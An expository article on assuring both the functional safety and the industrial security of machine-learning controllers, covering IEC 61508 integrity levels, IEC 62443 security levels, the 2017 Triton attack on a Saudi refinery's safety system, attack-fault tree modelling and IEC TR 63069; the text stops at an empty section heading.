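# Joint Safety and Security Assurance for Machine Learning Controllers

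## Functional safety, industrial security and learned controllers

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly or failing in a predictable, safe way. Industrial security protects the same kinds of system against deliberate attack. Engineers developed the two disciplines separately, and each has its own root standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508, which dates from 1998, covers functional safety. The IEC 62443 series, which grew out of the work of an American committee that started in 2002, covers industrial security.

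Both standards were developed for controllers whose behaviour a programmer had written down. Engineers now also train neural networks to brake cars, run chemical processes and issue collision warnings to pilots, and nobody writes down what such a network does in each situation. This makes co-assurance, the practice of assuring a system's safety and security with planned exchange between the two efforts, harder than it already was with ordinary software.

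### Hazards and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, where harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024) takes these definitions from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (electrical, electronic and programmable electronic) usefully describes a hazard as a state or event in which most of the causes of an accident are already present, so that one or two more, perhaps outside anyone's control, are enough to cause it.

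*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The hazard analysis identifies the safety function the machine needs. Once the cover is 5 mm open, a circuit must cut the motor's power and apply a brake, and the blade must stop within one second. The risk assessment then determines how dependable this function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover. IEC calls this dependability safety integrity, and the example requires level 2 of 4. The requirement covers the whole chain from the switch on the cover to the brake, because a worn brake would leave the operator unprotected even if the switch worked perfectly.

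Functional safety is only one part of safety. A sensor that cuts power to an overheating motor is part of it, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although both guard against the same hazard. The distinction matters for security because an attacker may reach a sensor circuit over a network but cannot reach insulation that way. Malm and colleagues argue more generally that cyberattacks threaten safeguards but only rarely threaten inherently safe designs.

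In a process plant, the safety functions often sit in a safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary control system that runs the plant from hour to hour. The safety system brings the plant to a safe state when it detects a hazardous condition, but it also has to avoid acting without cause, since every false alarm shuts down production. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, divides such a system into detectors, a logic solver (one or more computers) and actuating items such as valves and brakes.

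### Random failures and the safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts failures by cause. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and comes from physical degradation, as when a relay contact welds shut. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake, for instance in the specification or the software, and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design or the procedure. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Morgan (2018) finds the definition of random failure incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that corrupt a bit in memory. The timing is random, but arguably nothing has degraded. The boundary is therefore slightly unclear, but it matters a great deal because IEC 61508 handles the two kinds of failure quite differently.

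Engineers can estimate the rates of random failures from field data, so these failures get numerical targets. The safety integrity level (SIL) is the grade of dependability that a safety function needs, from 1 (lowest) to 4. A function that has to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, works in low demand mode, and its target is the average probability that it will fail when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the target is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

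| SIL | Low demand mode: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous mode: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, means one such failure in about 1,140 years of operation. The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) treats those figures as the best that a single, relatively complex system can achieve at present.

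IEC 61508 does not prescribe a method for choosing the SIL, but the usual reasoning comes down to a division. Suppose that pressure in a reactor would run away about once in ten years, and that without protection each runaway would burst the vessel and kill an operator. The untreated frequency is 0.1 per year. Suppose also that the company, within the law, tolerates such a death no more than once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 per year. The shutdown function may then fail on at most

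0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

of the demands, or one in 500. That falls in the SIL 2 band. (The band is wide: a function that fails on 0.008 of demands is also SIL 2 and would miss this target by a factor of four.) If a mechanical relief valve independently deals with nine runaways in ten, only 0.01 per year are left for the shutdown function, the permitted probability rises to 0.02, and SIL 1 is enough. The word "independently" carries a lot of weight here. Anything that disables the valve and the shutdown function together makes the division wrong.

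The designer then checks the hardware against the target. Suppose the shutdown channel has a constant rate λ of dangerous failures that its self-checks miss, and a technician tests it fully every τ hours. The chance that the channel has failed in this way by time t after a test is roughly λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval between tests. If λ is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the test is done once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average is about 0.0018, just under the limit of 0.002. More frequent tests or better self-checks would lower it.

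A second channel can make failure much less likely if the two channels fail independently. If each fails on one demand in a hundred, both fail together on one in ten thousand. Ron Bell, who chaired the IEC working group on functional safety and described the standard's draft in the 1990s, points out that a specification error in the software makes the duplicated parts fail at the same moment, so the second channel adds no protection. Building the second channel with different technology or in a different programming language may help, but Bell doubts how much, since most software mistakes are already in the specification that both channels share.

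Most learned controllers act continuously. Bell cautions that almost any fault in continuous control is likely to create danger at once. In a protection system, by contrast, a faulty part does little damage if someone replaces it within a few hours, because a demand is unlikely to arrive in the meantime.

### Systematic failures and prescribed methods

Systematic failures are hard to measure by running the system and counting them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures occur less often than 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁷ hours (some 3,400 years) of operation without a dangerous failure, and would have to start again after each change to the software.

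IEC 61508 instead prescribes how people must work. Its safety lifecycle runs from concept through hazard analysis, design and operation to decommissioning, with planned checks along the way. Within it, tables grade development techniques for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended, and the demands rise with the SIL. Bell's example from the software design table includes formal methods (mathematical specification and proof), a modular approach and coding standards.

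IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a developer claim the numerical target for a safety function once the design meets every requirement in the standard. Those requirements are based on industry experience and judgement. The figure attached to a SIL 3 function therefore rests partly on a calculation about hardware and partly on an assumption that careful methods leave few dangerous mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for kinds of software with which industry has long experience, but there is much less to support it for a new kind.

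Car makers use an adaptation, ISO 26262, which replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D. An engineer rates each hazardous event on how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could hurt someone, and how well the driver or others could still control it. A table converts the three ratings into an ASIL or shows that ordinary quality management is enough. Loss of braking at motorway speed scores high on all three. ISO 26262 doesn't use the division from the reactor example, but it still sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and graded methods for dealing with mistakes. It leaves out hazards that arise without any fault, which the companion standard ISO 21448 covers, and cybersecurity, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

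IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but leaves the precautions against them to other standards, mainly IEC 62443. The third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), keeps this division. Its final vote closed on 13 November 2026.

### Threats, zones and security levels

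Security engineers define risk differently. IEC 62443 defines it as an expected loss, which depends on how likely a given threat is to exploit a given vulnerability and on the consequences if it does. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do damage through unauthorised access, denial of service, or the destruction, disclosure or alteration of data. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as a default password on a pump controller. Losses include stolen recipes and halted production lines as well as injuries.

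The basic unit of protection is the zone, a group of equipment with common security needs. A conduit is a controlled channel between zones. Malm and colleagues describe a single safety function in which the sensor, the safety logic and the power control element form three zones joined by two conduits. An engineer who applies IEC 62443 separates safety-related, wireless, temporary and externally connected equipment from the rest, and assesses the risk for each zone and conduit. If everything along the safety function has the same security needs, the engineer can treat it as one asset.

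Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level (SL), which describes the attacker it has to withstand. A system with no security requirements has level 0.

| SL | The attacker to resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in particular: casual or coincidental violation |
| 2 | An intentional attacker with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An intentional attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
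| 4 | An intentional attacker with sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and high motivation |

The target level comes from the risk assessment. A product's capability level is the highest level it can provide when properly configured. The finished installation has an achieved level, which the owner compares with the target. A poorly configured product can easily fall below its capability level.

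Malm and colleagues report that security levels do not correlate with safety integrity levels, so SL 3 does not correspond to SIL 3, even though both scales have four levels. A failure rate describes random events. The success of an attack depends on the attacker's resources, knowledge and motivation and on the system's vulnerabilities, none of which are random. The reactor calculation multiplied the frequency of runaways by the probability that the shutdown function fails when one occurs, which assumes that the two are independent. An attacker can disable the shutdown function and then cause the runaway. No physical process fixes how often that happens, and ten years without an attack do not establish a low rate, because a newly discovered flaw can suddenly change the probability of an attack succeeding.

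A vulnerability resembles a systematic fault in functional safety. It is part of the design and produces the same result whenever its conditions recur. In normal operation, those conditions may be so rare that the fault never shows. An attacker looks for them, so the first bug a security analyst wants to remove may be one that an accident analyst would consider harmless in practice.

Defences differ for the same reason. Malm and colleagues note that a safety function can rely on one very reliable component, such as a light curtain that detects a person. In security, one good countermeasure is not enough because attackers look for ways around it. Even an excellent firewall does not stop someone who has the password. Security engineers therefore use several layers of defence and expect to revise them, whereas the conditions that a safety analysis covers change rather slowly.

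### Controllers that learn

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. If its output moves physical equipment, or directly determines the movement, it is a learned controller. Usually it is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. At each moment t it computes

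aₜ = π(oₜ; θ)

where oₜ stands for the current sensor readings, aₜ for the action (a valve position, a braking force), θ for the weights and π for the function they define, the policy.

Training means searching for good values of θ. In imitation learning, the developer records what a skilled operator saw and did, and a training program adjusts θ until the network's actions come close to the operator's. Small errors can still carry the network into situations the operator never encountered, for which the recordings contain no guidance. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, normally in a simulator, and a formula written by the developer gives each step a reward r. The program adjusts θ to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Because the program optimises the reward as written, the network may behave badly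 if the formula leaves out something the developer took for granted.

A programmed controller might contain the line "if pressure exceeds 12 bar, open the valve". A reviewer can trace it to a requirement, check the number and test both branches. A trained network has no line that corresponds to the requirement. If it opens the valve above 12 bar, it does so through the joint effect of all its weights, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading them. Common measures of test thoroughness also lose their meaning. Functional safety engineers check that their tests exercise every branch of the code, but a typical network performs the same sequence of arithmetic for every input, so one test case may cover nearly all of the code while leaving almost all of the behaviour untested.

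In IEC 61508 terms, a trained network's mistakes are systematic failures. An ordinary network with fixed weights gives the same wrong output each time it receives the same input, and so does any copy of it. Developers often describe networks with statistics that look like entries in a SIL table, such as 99.9 per cent accuracy on test data. Such a figure holds only while the inputs in service resemble the test data, and new weather or a replaced sensor can change those inputs enough to invalidate it.

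An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a learned component give a wrong output. For example, a few small stickers on a stop sign can make the network behind a car's camera report a speed limit, even though a human driver still sees a stop sign. The attacker has not entered any zone or touched any conduit, the camera works, and its data arrives unaltered. The false information comes from the altered sign, and the system cannot block this route because it has to observe its surroundings.

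Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained component misbehaves later. Suppose a company trains a controller on its archive of past plant operation, and an insider has altered the records of one unusual start-up sequence so that the dangerous response looks like the normal one. The network learns the altered response along with thousands of sound ones. It performs well in tests unless a test includes that sequence. A check for changes to the installed software also passes, because the file is the one the developers built.

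### The assurance case

A checklist of development methods provides little evidence about a new kind of system, so developers may have to make an explicit assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. Safety cases, the older form, became a legal duty for offshore oil and gas installations in Britain after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

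A case consists of a claim to establish, evidence in the form of facts and records, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the machine with the blade, the top claim might be that the blade will not injure an operator who cleans it. The argument splits this into smaller claims that the analysis found all the ways in which a hand could reach a moving blade, that the blade stops within a second of the cover opening, and that the stopping function fails rarely enough. The hazard analysis, the records of timed stops and the failure-rate calculation support these claims respectively. Laying out the reasoning this way makes it easier to find gaps. For example, a critic can accept every stopping time and still object that the tests used a new brake.

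A security engineer would also object that, if the interlock runs on programmable electronics, each of those smaller claims assumes that the program in service is the one the engineers tested. A safety case may leave this assumption unstated, and an attacker who can rewrite the program makes the timed stops irrelevant. One remedy is to include the security claims in the safety case. Another is to keep a separate security case, which other people can maintain and revise whenever a new vulnerability appears, and to control carefully what passes between the two cases.

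The gaps are wider for a learned controller because the claims rest on unfamiliar kinds of evidence: test scores, training records, and proofs about a network's outputs over some range of inputs. Which assumptions of functional safety and industrial security fail when a controller learns its behaviour from data? Can a single argument based on the remaining assumptions cover both accidents and attacks?

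## The 2017 attack on a plant's safety system, and counting faults and attacks together

In 2017, intruders reprogrammed safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, using malicious software that analysts call Triton (also Trisis or HatMan). Nobody was hurt, and no learned controller was involved, but the attack violated an assumption of functional safety. The calculation that sets a safety integrity level treats the dangerous situation and the failure of the protection as unrelated events, and these intruders could have caused both.

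### The intrusion at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh, a joint venture founded by Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical, makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year, as well as fuels. Its safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, these controllers protected burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas.

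The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and a 2019 E&E News reconstruction of the investigation, based on documents and interviews, attribute the breach to a badly configured firewall. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) attributes it to phishing. The intruders then used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation that belonged to the ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers. Each controller has a physical key that blocks reprogramming unless it is turned to "program", but staff had left some keys in that position.

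On 2 June an early version of Triton tripped one controller within minutes, and the refinery shut down. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week.

At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down again. A Triconex controller runs copies of its program on redundant processors and compares them. The copies no longer matched, so the controllers went to their safe state. The engineers on shift had seen nothing abnormal on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and workstations that should have been isolated from it. A Saudi Aramco team found the Triton files along with plenty of other malware, and at first could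 not rule out an insider.

The second shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks far too low for the complete shutdown it describes. E&E News reports that the company's sales exceed $9 billion a year, so ten days' sales would be nearly $250 million. It also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the gap.

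The intruders' intentions are less clear than their actions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed Triton to disable the safety system while it appeared to run normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Sources told E&E News that the August shutdown was a mistake and that the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait, which is compatible with the department's allegation. According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, the intruders went back into the office network some weeks after the shutdown to find out how the refinery had responded.

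Petro Rabigh hired the American security company FireEye, whose *TRITON Attribution* (2018) linked the intrusion with "high confidence" to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government-owned institute in Moscow. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020. In June 2021 a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, on two counts concerning damage to an energy facility and one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The Department of Justice unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022, and a week later the Treasury extended its sanctions to Gladkikh and two of the institute's directors. The charges are allegations that a court would have to test.

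### When the two events are not independent

Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* credits the safety system with responding appropriately, and the plant did go to a safe state both times. But the redundant processors are designed to catch a hardware fault in one of them, and they caught Triton because it had bugs. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, warned in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) that it had no reason to think Triton's makers had left those bugs unfixed. The June attack was also recorded as a mechanical failure for two months, which is troubling because engineers estimate failure rates from field records.

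ICS-CERT also explains that Triton alone would not have caused a disaster, because a safety system does not run the process, and disabling it does not affect a process that is behaving correctly. People get hurt if the process goes wrong while the protection is down. In the reactor calculation, the frequency of this combination was the frequency of demands multiplied by the probability that the protection fails. Strictly, that should be the probability of failure *given that a demand has occurred*. Engineers may use the ordinary probability of failure only if the protection is equally likely to have failed whether or not a demand occurs. That assumption is reasonable when a cooling pump wears out and a relay in the shutdown system happens to be stuck.

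Some invented figures show how an attacker changes this calculation. Suppose a plant has one demand in 10 years and its protection fails on one demand in 1,000. Accidents then produce 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 hazardous events a year, or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose that once in 100 years an attacker disables the protection and then causes a demand. The probability that the protection fails on that demand is about 1, so attacks produce about 0.01 hazardous events a year, a hundred times as many as accidents do. Making the protection hardware ten times more reliable would reduce the total only from 0.0101 to 0.01001 events a year, which is less than one per cent.

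An attacker who only disables the protection does less harm. Assume again that there is one attack in 100 years, and that a yearly test reveals the tampering. The protection is then down for half a year on average after each attack, which adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to its probability of failure. With 0.1 demands a year from ordinary causes, the plant has 0.0006 hazardous events a year, six times the original figure. So most of the hundredfold increase comes from the attacker's ability to choose the moment. At Petro Rabigh the intruders controlled a workstation in the control system, so they may well have had that ability.

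Safety engineers allow for shared causes, commonly by assuming that some fraction of one channel's failures, called β and often set at a few per cent, will also affect the redundant channel. The fraction reflects experience with things like heat, vibration and maintenance mistakes, which are not timed to do the most harm, as an attack can be. A mechanical relief valve is a better defence against an attacker because nobody can reprogram it over a network. If it handles nine in ten of the runaways that the attacker can cause, the attack figure drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The share it handles may be lower, however, because an attacker who understands the process may look for a runaway that the valve is too small to relieve.

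### Faults and attacks in one tree

If attacks can dominate the result, it seems natural to put them into the same model as faults. Safety engineers already use fault trees, which start from an event to avoid, such as a burst vessel, and break it down through gates into basic failures, such as a stuck relay. The event at an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the event at an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For two independent inputs with probabilities p and q, the probability is pq at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) at an OR gate. Security engineers draw attack trees similarly, with the attacker's goal at the top and attack steps as leaves.

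An attack-fault tree combines a fault tree with an attack tree. Rajesh Kumar and Mariëlle Stoelinga introduced a quantitative version in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017). For the burst vessel, an AND gate would join "pressure runs away" and "shutdown fails". Under each, an OR gate would join an accidental cause and a malicious one. Both malicious causes depend on the same step, the capture of an engineering workstation, so the tree shows that they are not independent.

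Plain AND and OR gates do not represent the order of events, which matters in attacks, so Kumar and Stoelinga include gates that do. With a sequential AND, each step starts only after the previous one has finished, as when an intruder must take control of a workstation before altering a controller. With a priority AND, the inputs may run at the same time, but the output occurs only if they finish in a given order. With a functional dependency, one event, such as the loss of a power supply, triggers several others at once.

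A fault leaf has a failure rate λ, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) that the component has failed by time t. An attack leaf gives the duration, probability of success and cost of a step the attacker has to carry out. Kumar and Stoelinga translate the tree into timed automata (state machines with clocks) and simulate them many times. They can then estimate the probability of disruption within a given time and attacker's budget, or find the step that most influences the result.

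Marc Bouissou of the French electricity company EDF developed another kind of model, Boolean logic driven Markov processes, for reliability studies, and around 2010 he and Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès adapted it to security. It looks like a fault tree with extra arrows called triggers. Each leaf is a small Markov process, whose next state depends only on its present one, and it behaves differently when idle and when active. A trigger switches leaves from one mode to the other. In a reliability model, the failure of the main pump activates the standby pump, which can then fail too. In a security model, the success of one attack step activates the next. An attack leaf usually has a mean time to success, but for an event that happens at once or not at all, such as an employee opening a malicious attachment, it has a single probability. The analyst obtains the overall probability of the top event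 and a ranked list of the sequences that lead to it.

Siwar Kriaa, Bouissou and colleagues applied this method to an industrial case in *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* (2014). They began with a small example in which a safety requirement conflicts with a security requirement, then modelled a pipeline and its instrumentation and control system. The model produces one ranked list of the ways to reach a dangerous event, whether they start with an accident or an attacker, where separate teams would have kept two lists. It includes sequences in which a failed component makes an attack easier. However, the ranking depends on the mean times given to the attack steps, which are based on judgement because pipeline operators have no equivalent of failure records for attackers.

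A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what such a model adds to the earlier one. Let an intruder need two months on average to get from the office network to the engineering workstation, and another month to alter the safety program. The rates are a = 6 and b = 12 per year. The probability that both steps are complete by time t is

P(t) = 1 − (b·e^(−at) − a·e^(−bt)) / (b − a).

P is 0.60 if the defenders find and expel the intruder after three months, and 0.15 if they need only one month. Suppose also that the controllers' self-checks miss the altered program one time in five, and that an intruder who gets this far can cause a demand immediately. The probability that an attempt ends in a hazardous event is then 0.12 in the three-month case and 0.03 in the one-month case. Finding intruders sooner cuts the risk by almost three quarters, but a conventional calculation of hardware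 reliability does not include this benefit.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

The calculation assumes an attempted attack and does not estimate how often attempts occur. An analyst needs that frequency to add attacks to the 0.0001 accidental events a year, and many security engineers doubt that it exists in any useful sense.

Attack rates are hard to estimate partly because so few attacks have been recorded. If an industry has recorded one attack of a given kind, a standard 95 per cent interval for the number it should have expected runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the upper end is more than two hundred times the lower. More records would narrow the interval, but only if the underlying rate stayed constant. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, runs an annual survey of firms that operate industrial control systems. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents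 Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports the survey's largest single-year jump in incidents. An incident in such a survey need not have involved a safety controller, so the jump is weak evidence about the rate of attacks like Triton, but it does make a constant rate estimated over the previous ten years hard to defend.

Attack rates also depend on what people do. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), a joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and DOE, records that Schneider Electric issued a patch against Triton's route into its controllers. The patch lowers the probability of a successful attack at every plant that installs it, while a leaked copy of a working tool could raise that probability everywhere else. Attacks also differ from relay wear in that one group can target several plants, so the risks at those plants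 are not independent. The Department of Justice alleges that the same group studied similar refineries in the United States in early 2018 and tried, without success, to enter the computers of the company that owned them.

One reply is to stop estimating how often attacks happen and keep only the conditional probability, as in the calculation above. An engineer can then compare two designs against the same attacker, chosen from the four grades that the security levels of IEC 62443 already describe. This seems the most defensible use of the models, but a conditional probability can't be added to accidental events per year or looked up in the table of safety integrity levels.

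Another reply is to stop treating the attacker as a random process. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) argues that safety and security often have different metrics and that merging them into one number hides the difference. Its method leaves faults to chance but treats attack steps as choices, which the attacker can make after seeing what has failed. The result is a curve, known as a Pareto front, that relates what the attacker spends to how reliable the system remains. No single attack is best, because a cheap one may work only when a component is down, while an expensive one works at any time. The paper applies the method to cyberattacks on an oil pipeline. Cost is easier to discuss than frequency, because a defender can at least ask how many specialists an attack would take and for how long. But the cost of an attack is no more permanent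 than its frequency, since whoever wrote Triton paid to learn how one model of controller works, and anyone who obtains the code starts with the benefit of that work.

Analysts who do not know the exact numbers can also calculate with ranges. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) leaves times and costs as unknowns and computes the values for which an attack can succeed. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) puts imprecise quantities at the leaves and carries the imprecision up to the top. Sometimes a very rough range is enough. In the illustration, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.12, so attacks match the accidental figure of 0.0001 a year if someone tries about once in 1,200 years. A plant manager can judge that attempts are more frequent than that without knowing the true rate. With faster detection, the break-even point moves to about once in 310 years, and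 attacks are probably still the larger risk.

Sensitivity analysis cannot find a missing leaf, however. Triton exploited a flaw in the controller that its manufacturer did not know about. A careful analyst drawing the tree in 2016 might have included "attacker alters safety program" with a tiny probability, or left it out because no malware had ever done it. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds defences to the tree and queries it for a smart grid and an aerospace system. This should make the tree easier to revise when such a flaw comes to light, though somebody still has to notice the flaw. Under IEC TR 63069, IEC's technical report on combining the two standards, security engineers avoid the arithmetic by providing a protected environment within which the safety analysis holds.

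### A leaf for a learned component

Suppose a neural network now takes over the shutdown decision. What would its leaf have to contain?

For accidents, the tree needs the probability that the network fails on a demand. Developers usually have only an error rate on test data, which comes mostly from ordinary operation. The network might err on 0.001 of those test inputs but on 0.05 of inputs during a runaway reaction, which pushes temperatures and pressures outside their usual range, where training examples are scarce. With 0.1 demands a year, the higher rate gives 0.005 hazardous events a year instead of 0.0001, fifty times as many. (These numbers are invented too.) Independence fails here even without an attacker, because the condition that creates the demand also weakens the protection. The leaf therefore needs an error rate measured under demand conditions. To measure it, a developer may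 have to produce those conditions in a simulator and show that the simulator is accurate.

The tree also needs a definition of failure. A relay is either stuck or not, but a network that controls a valve may be wrong by two per cent or by sixty, for a tenth of a second or for a minute. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the physics of the plant. The analyst also cannot treat successive outputs as independent trials. A network that misreads one sensor pattern will keep misreading it while the pattern lasts, so an error rate per reading does not convert directly into a failure rate per hour.

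Attack leaves are also hard to quantify. For inputs chosen to mislead the network, researchers typically report the share of test inputs on which the attack works, given a limit on how much the attacker may change. To fill in the tree, an analyst needs the time and cost of producing such an input in a real plant, given what this attacker knows and can reach. Once found, the input may work every time and on every copy of the network, so a constant success rate per attempt describes it badly. Data poisoning happens before the plant starts up and may have no rate in service. It is closer to a hidden fault that has no effect until something triggers it. If the developer trained both the controller and its backup on the same altered records, the tree also needs a functional dependency between them, because a safety engineer can't treat their failures as independent and multiply two small probabilities.

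Nobody appears to have published an attack-fault tree with measured values for leaves that represent a neural network's wrong outputs. Kumar and Stoelinga's paper and the pipeline study by Kriaa and colleagues concern conventional components. An analyst could add "network gives wrong output" as a bottom-level event in either kind of model, and the software would accept any number for it, but for now that number would be a guess.

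## The IEC framework for using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together

The IEC committee for industrial measurement and control decided that engineers should manage safety and security in cooperation, rather than separately or as one integrated system. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as TR 63069, has safety engineers use IEC 61508 and security engineers use IEC 62443, and gives guidance on what they should share with each other. As a technical report, it contains recommendations but no requirements. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, adopted the same text as *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) and confirmed it in February 2026.

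### A protected environment for safety work

TR 63069 separates a safety domain, which covers the people, activities and results under IEC 61508, from a security domain, which covers those under IEC 62443. The security environment links the two and is defined as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". *IEC TR 63069* (Ladkin, 2019) quotes a longer description, which shows that this "area" is a collection of measures rather than a place. Some measures protect the perimeter, others protect exchanges between the units inside it, and others are in the units themselves. For the reactor in the earlier examples, they might be a firewall around the control network, checks on the messages from the pressure sensor, and the key that blocks reprogramming of the shutdown controller. Staff at Petro Rabigh left such keys in the "program" position,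 creating a gap in the plant's countermeasures.

Three guiding principles govern the relation between the domains. Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, explains them with a railway interlocking, the system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. (Hunter belonged to the working group that drafted TR 63069 but wrote in a personal capacity.)

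Under the principle on protecting safety, countermeasures should guard the safety functions against threats, and engineers should evaluate those functions on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". So the safety engineer calculates how often the interlocking will fail from causes such as worn relays, and leaves out the possibility that somebody has rewritten its program.

The principle on protecting security covers safety features that create a way around security countermeasures. For example, an emergency password meant for quick access to the interlocking may also let an attacker in. Operators who postpone patches to keep the interlocking stable leave published vulnerabilities unfixed.

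Hunter reads the compatibility principle as dealing mainly with the harm that security measures can do to safety functions. A patch to the security software may cause false alarms that block the interlocking, an expired certificate may lock out the staff who need to operate it, and a security test on the live system may trigger the interlocking.

### Two risk assessments that exchange results

Safety and security work both include a risk assessment, and a single assessment for both could save work. Malm and colleagues studied whether the two could be merged for machinery by comparing the standards' procedures and discussing them with companies. They began with the hypothesis that a complete merger is usually impractical, and they recommended cooperating at some steps and working separately at others.

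| Step | Functional safety | Industrial security | Contact between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Hazards, and the safety functions that could reduce them | Assets, threats and vulnerabilities | Close, because nobody controls a risk that nobody has found |
| Estimation | Severity and probability of injury, leading to a safety integrity level or its machinery equivalent | Likelihood of attack and its effects, including lost data and property, leading to a target security level | None needed: the two scales do not correspond |
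| Evaluation | Is the remaining risk of injury acceptable? | Is the remaining security risk acceptable? | Joint check, since a change for one side may affect the other |
| Treatment | Safety functions and other protective measures | Countermeasures, usually in layers | Close, to avoid measures that conflict |

The security team gains less than the safety team from the exchange at the identification step. A safety analysis shows the security team which parts of the control system an attacker could use to hurt people, but Malm and colleagues note that most of the material for a security assessment comes from elsewhere. They also find it hard to think of safety problems that cause a security risk.

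Differences in terminology can also disrupt the exchange. TR 63069 has a 12-entry table of terms with more than one definition, including "risk". Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, counts around 60 such terms across the two standards and finds moderate to significant differences in about half of them.

A planned successor, IEC TS 63069, would give the exchange a definite order. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a set of training slides by the process safety consultant Ian Gibson, describes a committee draft. The safety team first identifies hazards and assigns safety functions to layers of protection. The security team uses the hazards and their worst consequences to estimate the unmitigated risk and divide the system into zones and conduits. The safety team then writes its initial requirements, taking the zones into account. If the risk is still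 too high, the security team assesses it in detail, and the teams consolidate their requirements. If they cannot find an acceptable solution, the project has to reconsider its basic inputs, such as its policies or even what the plant is meant to do.

The safety team tells the security team the worst consequence of a hazard, but not its frequency. This suits the security team, which, according to Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), assumes that an incident will happen sooner or later. An extremely rare hazard can therefore become a high security priority, which is sensible if an attacker could cause it at will.

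### Lifecycle stages and process plants

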